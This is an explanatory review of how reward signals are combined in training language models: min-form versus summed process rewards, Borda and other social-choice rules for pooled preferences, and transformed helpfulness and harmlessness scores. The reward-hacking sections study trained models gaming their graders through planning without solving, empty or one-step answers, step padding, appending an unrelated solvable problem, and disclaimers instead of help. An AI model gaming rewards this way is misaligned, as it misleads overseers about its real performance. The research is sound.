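Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Stop Summation* that developers typically selected solutions by their lowest step score, whereas standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from a training run. The first three steps only plan the solution. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong, and the process reward model, whose scores can be negative here, puts all four below zero. The last column uses their alternative, the *min-form*:

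| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the min-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

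Training on the sum makes the planning steps more likely and all the solution steps less likely, including the two correct ones. A model can therefore raise its reward by planning without solving anything. Training on the min-form makes every step less likely, the first wrong step most of all.

Let w be the worst step of a solution with n steps. The min-form return of step t is

G(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

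When a solution is graded by its worst step, that step and all the steps before it share the blame, because the earlier steps helped lead to it. Later steps get no credit or blame, since they didn't change the minimum score.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, approximates this return without changing the code that adds up rewards. It first multiplies each score by a weight:

r\*(i) = r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / [exp(−r(1)/T) + … + exp(−r(n)/T)]

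The weights add up to 1, and lower scores get larger weights. The temperature T controls how much larger. For the scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.56 if T is 1 and 0.101 if T is 0.1, which is close to the minimum of 0.1. The table above uses a T of 1 to keep the example simple, but most of the training used 0.1.

PURE therefore still sums one term per step, much as history-based rewards can sum to any utility. But each step's term now depends on the scores of all the other steps, including later ones, so value is no longer additive over the steps.

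### What happened in training

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, a 2023 paper, had already described training on the minimum of the step scores, as well as on their average, product or maximum. Cheng and colleagues compared the minimum directly with the sum that reinforcement learning normally uses.

They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Some runs used only process rewards, some used only verifiable rewards, and some used process rewards throughout plus verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

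| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% |
| Process rewards, summed | About 30% at step 80 |
| Verifiable rewards only | 48.3% |
| Process rewards, min-form | 49.3% |
| Process rewards, min-form, plus some verifiable rewards | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of step rewards collapsed at training step 25, and adding verifiable rewards didn't prevent it. With the min-form, which uses the lowest step reward instead, process rewards needed about 30% as many training steps as verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

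The gap between the sum and the min-form is too large to be benchmark noise, but the differences among the successful runs are less certain. The five scores listed for the min-form run with process rewards alone average 48.3%, not 49.3%, which would tie it with the run that used verifiable rewards. Most of the mixed run's lead comes from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark on which it solved 33 problems and the other two runs solved 24 each. On the other four benchmarks, all three runs average between 45% and 46%.

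The comparison also doesn't show why the sum fails. Summing lets good steps make up for bad ones, but it also makes process rewards larger, so they can outweigh the verifiable reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Testing a sum rescaled to the same size as the minimum would have separated these effects.

It is also unclear how closely training should approximate the minimum. In a shorter test on Qwen2.5-7B, a temperature of 0.1 gave an average accuracy of 45.6%, while 0.01 and 1 both gave 42.8%. Some of the benchmarks are so small that a few problems account for much of this gap.

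### Three kinds of reward hacking

The min-form delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. With process rewards alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every such experiment. They describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

Summing the step scores leads the model to plan without solving, as in the nine-step example. In one case, the model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression, such as "Combine any constant terms", but never put in the numbers.

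Single-step answers come from the *baseline*, the typical reward that training subtracts, as in GRPO. One version subtracted the average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8, a one-step solution ends up with 0.7 and a ten-step solution with −0.2. The process reward model separated steps at blank lines, so the model being trained learned to write whole solutions without them. Cheng and colleagues avoided this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

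The process reward model itself causes the empty answers, in which the trained model wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it can give a high score to a harmless opening that never leads to a solution. Changing the rule for combining scores can't fix this, because the sum, mean, product and minimum of a single score are all the same. Verifiable rewards can fix it, because an empty answer fails the check.

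Verifiable rewards can also miss problems. In a run that used both kinds of reward but doubled the process rewards, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the automatic check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Averaging, dividing and counting steps

Averaging looks like a simple way to stop solutions from gaining by being long. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that it can have the opposite effect. Their process reward model writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. One of the rewards they tested was

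0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × verdict

Models trained on this reward split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step in four is wrong, 75% of the steps are correct, but if the same error is one step in 40, 97.5% are correct. On one problem, the model used 19 steps early in training and 39 later, when it spread basic additions over several steps. Of the four rewards that Rahman and colleagues tested, this one led to the lowest test accuracy.

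Another reward scored each step +1 or −1, divided that score by the number of steps, and credited each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. In a correct ten-step solution, the credit falls from 1.0 for the first step to 0.1 for the last. A correct solution written as one step gets 1.0 throughout. Without a penalty for doing so, the model wrote its whole solution as one step. The process reward model usually approved the opening part, so the model was rewarded even if a mistake came later.

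With suitable constraints, summing the step rewards did not reduce accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues combined the sum, weighted at 20%, with the verdict, accuracy averaged 41.2% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for checking against the true answers.

The best method, which reached 44.0%, didn't add up step scores. It started from the verdict and ignored correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. It also needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one, solutions kept getting longer and the process reward model missed more of their errors.

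Using only the verdict also allowed reward hacking. Before Rahman and colleagues added strict formatting rules, models learned to append an unrelated problem they could solve. The process reward model graded the appended problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Rahman and colleagues didn't test the minimum. Splitting a correct step into smaller correct steps can't raise the minimum, so using it as the score shouldn't reward padding. But it could still reward a model for merging steps if merging makes an error harder to detect.

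### Later tests of the minimum

The most direct later comparison is in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, where Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen3 models on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. Each solution received a single reward equal to its lowest step score, or 0 if it had no readable final answer. This tests the minimum without PURE's way of assigning credit to steps.

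One experiment replaced the minimum of the step scores with their mean and changed nothing else. With the minimum, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above the untrained model's, and the reward levelled off at about 0.75. With the mean, the reward approached its maximum of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. This is strong evidence that averaging can cause reward hacking by itself, though it comes from one dataset and one process reward model.

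Other evidence suggests that using the minimum is not enough to prevent reward hacking if the process reward model is easy to exploit. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) reran PURE's code with two new process reward models. They trained one on the human marks in PRM800K and the other on the same solutions without the marks, using a language model's own judgements. With the first, the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps, even though the objective used the minimum. With the second, all three runs finished without any sign of hacking.

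When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the second process reward model, its answers also collapsed, shrinking to a single step after about 100 training steps. With the reward model trained on human marks, the answers were empty after about 30. The researchers didn't test the sum, so their results don't show that the minimum is useless. They also used twice the learning rate that Cheng and colleagues had used for process rewards alone, which may have sped up the collapse.

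Averaging step scores can work when it is combined with verifiable rewards. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared PURE with a method that adds the average step score to the reward for a correct answer. On MATH, PURE was only slightly ahead, by 64.2% to 64.0% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 71.4% to 71.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Its lead was larger on AIME 2024, a harder competition, though one with only 30 problems. The larger model found at least one correct answer for 57% of those problems with PURE and 38% with the averaging method, where both figures are means over sample sizes from 8 to 128.

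Ding and colleagues object that taking the minimum discards information about the better steps. In their method, each token gets a score for its part of the solution plus an advantage for the final answer. This adds two judgements about the same part but doesn't sum scores across parts. The method reached 64.4% and 72.0% on MATH. When they trained on the process scores alone, the model's answers shrank to short, meaningless strings. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) similarly adds a step's score to the outcome advantage when training agents.

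### Choosing among finished solutions

Cheng and colleagues borrowed the minimum from best-of-N selection, where the evidence for it is mixed. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the minimum worked well for picking a single solution, while the product worked well for weighted voting, in which the scores of solutions with the same answer are combined. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the mean was slightly better than the minimum, but adopted the minimum anyway on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. *SCAN* (2025) got better results by weighting votes by the minimum than by picking the solution with the highest minimum.

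In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested how much the choice of rule matters when the solutions and the process reward model stay the same. Zheng deleted one necessary step from a solution without changing its final answer, scored the shortened version, put it into a pool of 32 solutions to the same problem, and checked whether the selected solution changed.

The selection was more easily disturbed with the product than with the *geometric mean* (the nth root of the product of n scores) in all 14 combinations of seven process reward models and two datasets. On average, it changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product. The gap between the product and the minimum was similar, at 10.1 points.

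Part of the reason is arithmetic. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, deleting the 0.7 raises the product by 43%, even if the argument no longer makes sense without that step. The same deletion raises the geometric mean by only 5%. Deleting a step raises the minimum only if that step had the single lowest score. In practice, the process reward model may also give the remaining steps lower scores because of the gap.

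The effect was much smaller for a Qwen process reward model whose developers recommend the product. The differences between the product and the geometric mean were 1.3 and 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. With the original solutions, the two rules chose different solutions for 121 of 500 problems in one dataset and 216 of 500 in the other, but this rarely changed whether the answer was correct. Both rules got 447 answers right in the first dataset, and they got 372 and 369 right in the second.

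### What a step score measures

The best rule also depends on what developers trained the process reward model to estimate. Some models estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate the chance that the language model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. Suppose these chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 after three successive steps. The last score already reflects the earlier steps, so adding all three would count the same chance of success several times. Taking the minimum would give the solution a low grade because success was uncertain at the start.

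This probably explains why using only the last step's score works well for some process reward models and badly for others. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* found that this worked poorly for models trained on human marks for each step, but much better for models trained on estimates of eventual success. *SPARE* (2025) also got its best results from the last score, while the minimum and product of the step scores sometimes did worse than a model that scored only the whole solution.

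The last score can also work for a model that judges correctness. Gadetsky and colleagues instructed their model to mark every step after the first error as wrong, so a low last score can reflect an earlier mistake. For all four language models they tested, average accuracy differed by no more than about one percentage point between selecting by the last score and selecting by the product.

When scores estimate the chance of eventual success, a sum can be correct if it adds the changes in the scores instead of the scores themselves. In the example, the first step brings the chance to 0.5, and the next two raise it by 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.9. These changes are differences of potentials, so splitting a step into smaller ones doesn't change the total.

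## Many annotators, one Bradley–Terry score

The sums so far have run over the parts of one response or one episode. A reward model also combines different people's preferences, because developers usually fit one score per response to everyone's choices. This makes sense under the assumptions that Sun and colleagues set out, where annotators are noisy judges of one true score. If annotators want different things, the score is a compromise between them, determined by the training formula.

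### What the fitted scores rank

Suppose 51% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the response they rank higher, so A wins a majority against both of the others. But if we fit Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, B gets the highest score, 1.51, while A gets 0.80 and C gets 0. These scores predict the following choices:

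| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions are wrong for every pair, because no three scores can reproduce these choices. But each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its two pairs, is correct. B wins 49% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 74.5%. The predicted shares for B, 67% and 82%, have the same average. For A, the actual and predicted averages are both 51%.

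This average is the response's *Borda score*, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled choices rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly random pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

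The proof starts from the condition for the best fit. Training stops changing a response's score when the share of comparisons it should win, according to the model, equals the share it actually wins:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

Here z runs over the whole pool of responses, and a response counts as winning half of its comparisons with itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this identity to Zermelo's 1929 paper on chess. Every response is compared with the same pool, so the right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for all of them. A response with a higher r(y) therefore always has a higher Borda score.

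DPO follows the same rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference model. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up with this voting rule even if they meant to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

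### How the pool of responses changes the winner

The theorem also holds when some responses are more common than others, as long as developers draw both members of each pair independently from the same pool. The Borda score then gives more weight to common opponents. In the example, B scores higher than A only because everyone prefers B to C. If C makes up less than 2% of the pool, those comparisons are too rare to put B ahead, and A gets the higher score. Whether A or B scores higher therefore depends on C's share of the pool, even though nobody ranks C first and nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Adding near-copies of C would have the same effect as making C more common.

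More data doesn't solve this problem, because the problem depends on which comparisons developers collect. Shirali and colleagues also found it in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The fourth answer had the highest average value, but the third had the highest Borda score, even though each group ranked it second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

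Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who prefer A pretend to rank B last, B's Borda score falls from 0.745 to 0.49, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.51. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators this incentive to misreport.

Other details of training can change the voting rule. Many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, so A would come first.

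Real reward models also can't score each response independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Luise Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one response above another even if every annotator prefers the second. This can't happen with unrestricted scores, since a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda score.

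### Why a Borda score is not an average utility

Now suppose there are only two responses. For 60% of people, A is better than B by 3 units of utility, and for the other 40%, B is better than A by 10. If we set each person's worse option to 0, A has an average utility of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and B has 0.4 × 10 = 4.0. But if each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins more often:

0.6 × 95.3% + 0.4 × 0.005% = 57%

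This is because the logistic curve flattens out. A lead of 3 already makes someone choose A 95% of the time, so a lead of 10 can't have much more effect. Raising the minority's gain from 10 to 100 would leave A's share at 57%. If the chance of choosing a response instead rose in proportion to its lead, the response with the higher average utility would be chosen more often in the pooled data.

When people always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda score is an average over people, where each person contributes the share of the other responses that they rank below it. In the three-response example, 51% of people rank B above one of the two others and 49% rank it above both, so B scores 0.51 × ½ + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745. The overall ranking therefore comes from a sum over people, but each term is the response's position in that person's ranking, not a utility, and it depends on which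 other responses are in the pool.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This spares most users a small annoyance, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

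No better fitting procedure can solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that populations with different average utilities can produce identical pooled choices. They also found that ranking by Borda score matches ranking by average utility if people's utilities differ from the average in the same random way for every response, independently across responses, and a mild technical condition holds. This assumption about random differences reasonably describes careless mistakes, but not two groups that consistently disagree about the same answers.

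### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The comparison with average utility matters only if average utility is the right goal. The main argument that it is, or something close to it, comes from a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries meet the axioms of expected utility.
2. Society's preferences over the same lotteries meet them too.
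3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. (This is *Pareto indifference*.)

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant. Pareto indifference means society's utility can depend only on the list of individual utilities. Expected utility means an even gamble between two outcomes has a utility halfway between the utilities of the two outcomes, for each person and for society. So the function that turns individual utilities into society's must preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does this.

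The theorem rules out the planner who adds square roots of wellbeing. Suppose two people can each have 5 for certain, or toss a coin to decide who gets 9 and who gets 1. If each person's utility equals their wellbeing, both expect 5 either way and are indifferent. But the planner values the certain outcome at 2√5 ≈ 4.47 and the coin toss at √9 + √1 = 4, which violates Pareto indifference.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses Harsanyi's theorem to justify training AI systems on a weighted sum of people's utilities. Critics object that the theorem doesn't supply the weights. If we multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, they still represent the same preferences, but she counts ten times as much in an unweighted sum. Equal weights are meaningful only if we can compare one person's gains with another's.

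In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being chosen for every annotator, so the scores measure how consistently people choose. Someone who picks B nearly every time might care about it a great deal, or might just be decisive. Treating the 10 in the example as a larger benefit than the 3 assumes that people who care equally also choose equally consistently.

The other standard objection concerns fairness. Suppose two equally deserving patients need the same kidney. The expected sum of utilities is the same whether we give it to the first patient or toss a coin. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that society may reasonably prefer the coin, because it gives both patients a chance. That preference violates the second premise, since the independence axiom doesn't allow a coin toss between two equally good outcomes to be better than either one. Defenders of the theorem can reply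 that unfair treatment is bad for people, so their utilities should include it.

### How much average utility training can lose

If average utility is the goal, we can ask how far a method might fall short of it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured this by *distortion*, a term from voting theory:

distortion = (highest possible average utility) / (average utility the method achieves), in the worst case over populations

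A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that a method can end up with a fifth of the best average utility. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)])). Here β measures how sharply choices respond to utility and is different from the β that sets the strength of the drift penalty. People choose the best possible response over the worst 73% of the time when β = 1 and almost always when β = 10.

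The results depend on how much the logistic curve flattens between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1. This is the ratio of its slope at 0 to its average slope:

d = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

| Method | Distortion | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least d, with many responses | 1.08 | 5.0 |
| Nash learning | d | 1.08 | 5.0 |
| RLHF and DPO, with no limit on drift | at most d² | 1.17 | 25 |

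*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a policy without a reward score. The goal is a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of their comparisons. The proof for Nash learning applies the flattening ratio only once, because it compares the trained policy directly with the best one. The proof for Borda applies the ratio twice, because it compares both the winner and the best response with the rest of the pool. Borda's d² bound may be too pessimistic, but its worst-case distortion is definitely higher than Nash learning's. For large β, it is at least about β, compared with about β/2 for Nash learning.

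An example shows why every method loses something. With β = 10, suppose 4.8% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every pair then splits the population 50:50, because the minority's near-certain votes for the special response balance the majority's slight preference against it. The special response has five times the average utility of the others, but if each person gives only one comparison, the data don't show which response it is.

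RLHF can do much worse when the trained policy has to stay close to a reference model. Suppose almost all comparisons involve response C, but the reference model hardly ever writes C, so the trained policy can only choose between A and B. Let β = 10, and suppose one person in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0, while everyone else values A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1. A has 500 times the average utility of B. But the few people who value B make it beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets the higher score and RLHF chooses it.

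Gölz and colleagues proved that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way. DPO has the same problem, while Nash learning's distortion stays at d. But the example works only if C is more than 20,000 times as common as A or B in the comparisons while the reference model almost never writes it. Developers often compare responses that the reference model wrote, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

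### What other rules would choose

The table applies several other ways of combining people's preferences to the two examples. The results for the three-response example use assumed utilities of 1, ½ and 0 for each person's first, second and third choices. Where the table gives percentages, the policy should answer at random in those proportions.

| Rule | 51% A, B, C; 49% B, C, A | 60% gain 3 from A; 40% gain 10 from B |
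|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | A |
| Mean utility | B | B |
| Maximal lottery | A | A |
| Maximin | A 33%, B 67% | A 77%, B 23% |
| Nash welfare | A 2%, B 98% | A 60%, B 40% |

*Maximin* makes the worse-off group as well off as possible. In the second example, answering A 77% of the time gives both groups an expected gain of 2.3. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to reward models for different groups. *Nash welfare*, which is not directly related to Nash learning, multiplies everyone's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both responses have the same total utility, but the first has the higher product, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

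Maximin and Nash welfare both depend on information that comparisons don't contain. If we add 10 to the majority's utilities for both responses in the second example, their choices don't change, and B still has the higher mean. But both rules now always choose B, because the majority is well off with either response. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, the only way to combine each response's rewards so that the ranking never depends on such shifts is a weighted sum plus a constant.

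The mean has the opposite weakness because it depends on the units of utility. If we divide the minority's utilities by ten, maximizing the mean leads to answering A instead, while maximizing Nash welfare still leads to answering A 60% of the time. A developer therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each person to use Nash welfare, how to compare people's gains to use the mean, and both to use maximin.

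Developers could learn more about people's utilities by asking each person more questions. With only one comparison per person, they can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of annotator in some models, though only under assumptions about the structure of preferences.

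*Maximal lotteries* depend only on pairwise majorities. A maximal lottery is a random choice of response that no other response, or mixture of responses, would beat on average. If a majority prefers one response to every other, the lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes the responses in the cycle. Nash learning without a drift penalty finds this lottery.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, used RLHF and a method that approximates maximal lotteries to train a small language model to name its favourite colour. Of five simulated people, two ranked the colours red, green, blue and three ranked them blue, red, green. With RLHF, the model answered red almost every time, although a majority put blue first. Without green as an option, it answered blue. With the maximal-lottery method, it answered blue in both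 cases. When the preferences formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time with the maximal-lottery method, but converged on one arbitrary colour with RLHF.

These results confirm the theory in a very simple setting, but they don't show that the majority's choice is better. In the three-response example, a maximal lottery always gives A, which 49% of people rank last, although B is everyone's first or second choice.

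Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a reward model to estimate a distribution of scores for each response. In the three-response example, A would have a wide distribution and B a narrower one, so a cautious developer who judged responses by the low end of their distributions would choose B. The second example has only two responses, so the method would have only one number to learn from, A's 57%, which can't show that the minority cares more.

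The method was tested on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A distributional model did so for 13% when responses were compared by the low end of their scores, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. When responses were compared by their average scores, the distributional model preferred the harmful one for 32% of the prompts, so the improvement came from using the low end of the scores.

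*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes changing the training formula so that the fitted scores follow other voting rules. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such alternatives make the choice of rule more explicit, but some of the work is not yet settled practice.

### Different answers for different groups

A system doesn't need a single compromise if it can give different people different answers. In the second example, answering A to the 60% and B to the 40% gives everyone what they prefer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a version of Nash learning that uses what the system knows about a user's groups and needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, its distortion is at most d within every group at once, even if the groups overlap. When almost everyone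 in a group has the same favourite response, the group's distortion approaches 1, provided the policy is allowed to drift far enough to give that response.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure the results. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

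This doesn't help when one decision affects everybody. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied such decisions using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, and preferences between chatbot responses. They estimated each person's utility from that person's choices and measured how much better or worse off people would be than if the system chose at random.

Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data were worse off under pooled RLHF than under random choice, and some were worse off even when the system maximised average utility. The researchers then required that nobody lose more than a set amount. This protected the people who would have lost most but lowered average utility, and the drop was due to a small number of people whose limits were binding.

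Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the best policy under such limits still maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise lose too much. The results rely on a simplified model in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features (15 features for the chatbot data).

### The case for keeping Borda

Borda tends to choose responses that many people find acceptable, which seems better than majority rule in the three-response example. It also limits the influence of extreme preferences. That hurts the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A system that maximised estimated average utility would reward annotators for exaggerating how much they care.

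The drawback of favouring broadly acceptable responses is that they can be bland. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda score, even though long and short ones both have higher average utility. But the difference in Borda scores is tiny, since medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons. It matters only if training pushes the policy hard towards the highest score.

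A system would preserve more of the annotators' disagreement if it chose between two responses with the probabilities that its fitted scores predict, instead of always picking the one with the higher score. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, this policy has the same average effect on each person's welfare as asking a random annotator each time, provided the training questions are typical of those the system will face. When annotators always choose what they prefer, the policy also removes the incentive to misreport, because lying can't help someone whose own answer might be the one the system follows. Annotators can gain by ranking B last only when the system always picks the top score.

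Borda is also practical because it needs one anonymous comparison per person and produces one score per response, which developers can use with standard training methods. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person judges each comparison. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the majority for each comparison is then just one person's choice.

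How much developers would gain by switching depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices reflect their utilities. With β = 1, Borda guarantees at least 85% of the best average utility, and no method with one comparison per person can guarantee more than 92%. With β = 10, these figures fall to 4% and 20%. Even the best rule can therefore lose most of the possible benefit when a few people care a great deal and the rest hardly at all. In such cases, asking each person a second question may help more than combining the answers differently.

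## Adding scores for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness

Even a single person can want several things from a response, such as help, safety and accuracy. Developers often train a separate reward model for each quality and add up the scores, sometimes with weights. Using one reward model for everything has its own problems. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. According to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the policy learned to exploit the harmlessness part, and Bai's team had to change the mix of data.

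Suppose response A scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while response B scores 0.9 for both. A has the higher sum, 2.0 to 1.8, because its high helpfulness score outweighs its negative harmlessness score. An extra point also adds the same amount to the sum whichever quality it comes from and however high that score already is, so training favors whichever score is easiest to raise, even if that quality is already good enough.

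*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the plain sum of helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, the model replied with pleasantries, a smiley face and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, but didn't suggest a topping. The pleasantries raised its helpfulness score, and the disclaimer raised its harmlessness score.

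### Scoring the chance that a response is good

Wang and colleagues start from the goal that the trained model should write what the starting model would write if we kept only its good responses. This multiplies the starting probability of each response by the chance that the response is good. As in the derivation of DPO, training on a reward u with a drift penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the same probability by exp(u/β). If β is 1, the two match when

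u = log P(good)

For other values of β, the same u raises the chance to the power 1/β, which makes the selection stricter or looser.

They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of this, so

u = log [1 / (1 + exp(−[r − r_ref]))]

This is the *log-sigmoid* transformation. If people judge each quality independently, the chance that a response is good on every count is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is the sum of the transformed scores. With both reference scores at 0, the two responses compare as follows:

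| Response | Raw sum | Transformed sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 and −2 | 2.0 | −0.02 − 2.13 = −2.15 | 12% |
| B: 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.34 − 0.34 = −0.68 | 51% |

The independence assumption can fail. If half of all people are lenient and approve of a response on both counts, while the other half approve on neither, the chance of approval on both is 50%, but the formula gives 25%.

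The transformation also gives diminishing returns. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If β is 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change seems better, since a reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart.

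The reference is necessary because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score doesn't change A's 0.2 lead on the raw sum. But if we transform the new scores without also adding 3 to the reference, A gets −0.33 and B gets −0.36, so A wins again.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For harmlessness alone, the reference was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, it was a score that only 15% of the starting model's responses would beat. When they combined the two qualities, they used the references in place of weights. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its score level off sooner, so training focuses more on the other.

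The main baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. A response succeeded if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum produced more successes at every amount of drift from the starting model. Its lead was largest at high drift, where reward hacking made the raw sum's results worse. It also did better in best-of-N selection and at low drift. Both involve little reward hacking, so capping high scores is probably not the only benefit. However, a larger reward model judged success, and it was trained on the same human choices as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors.

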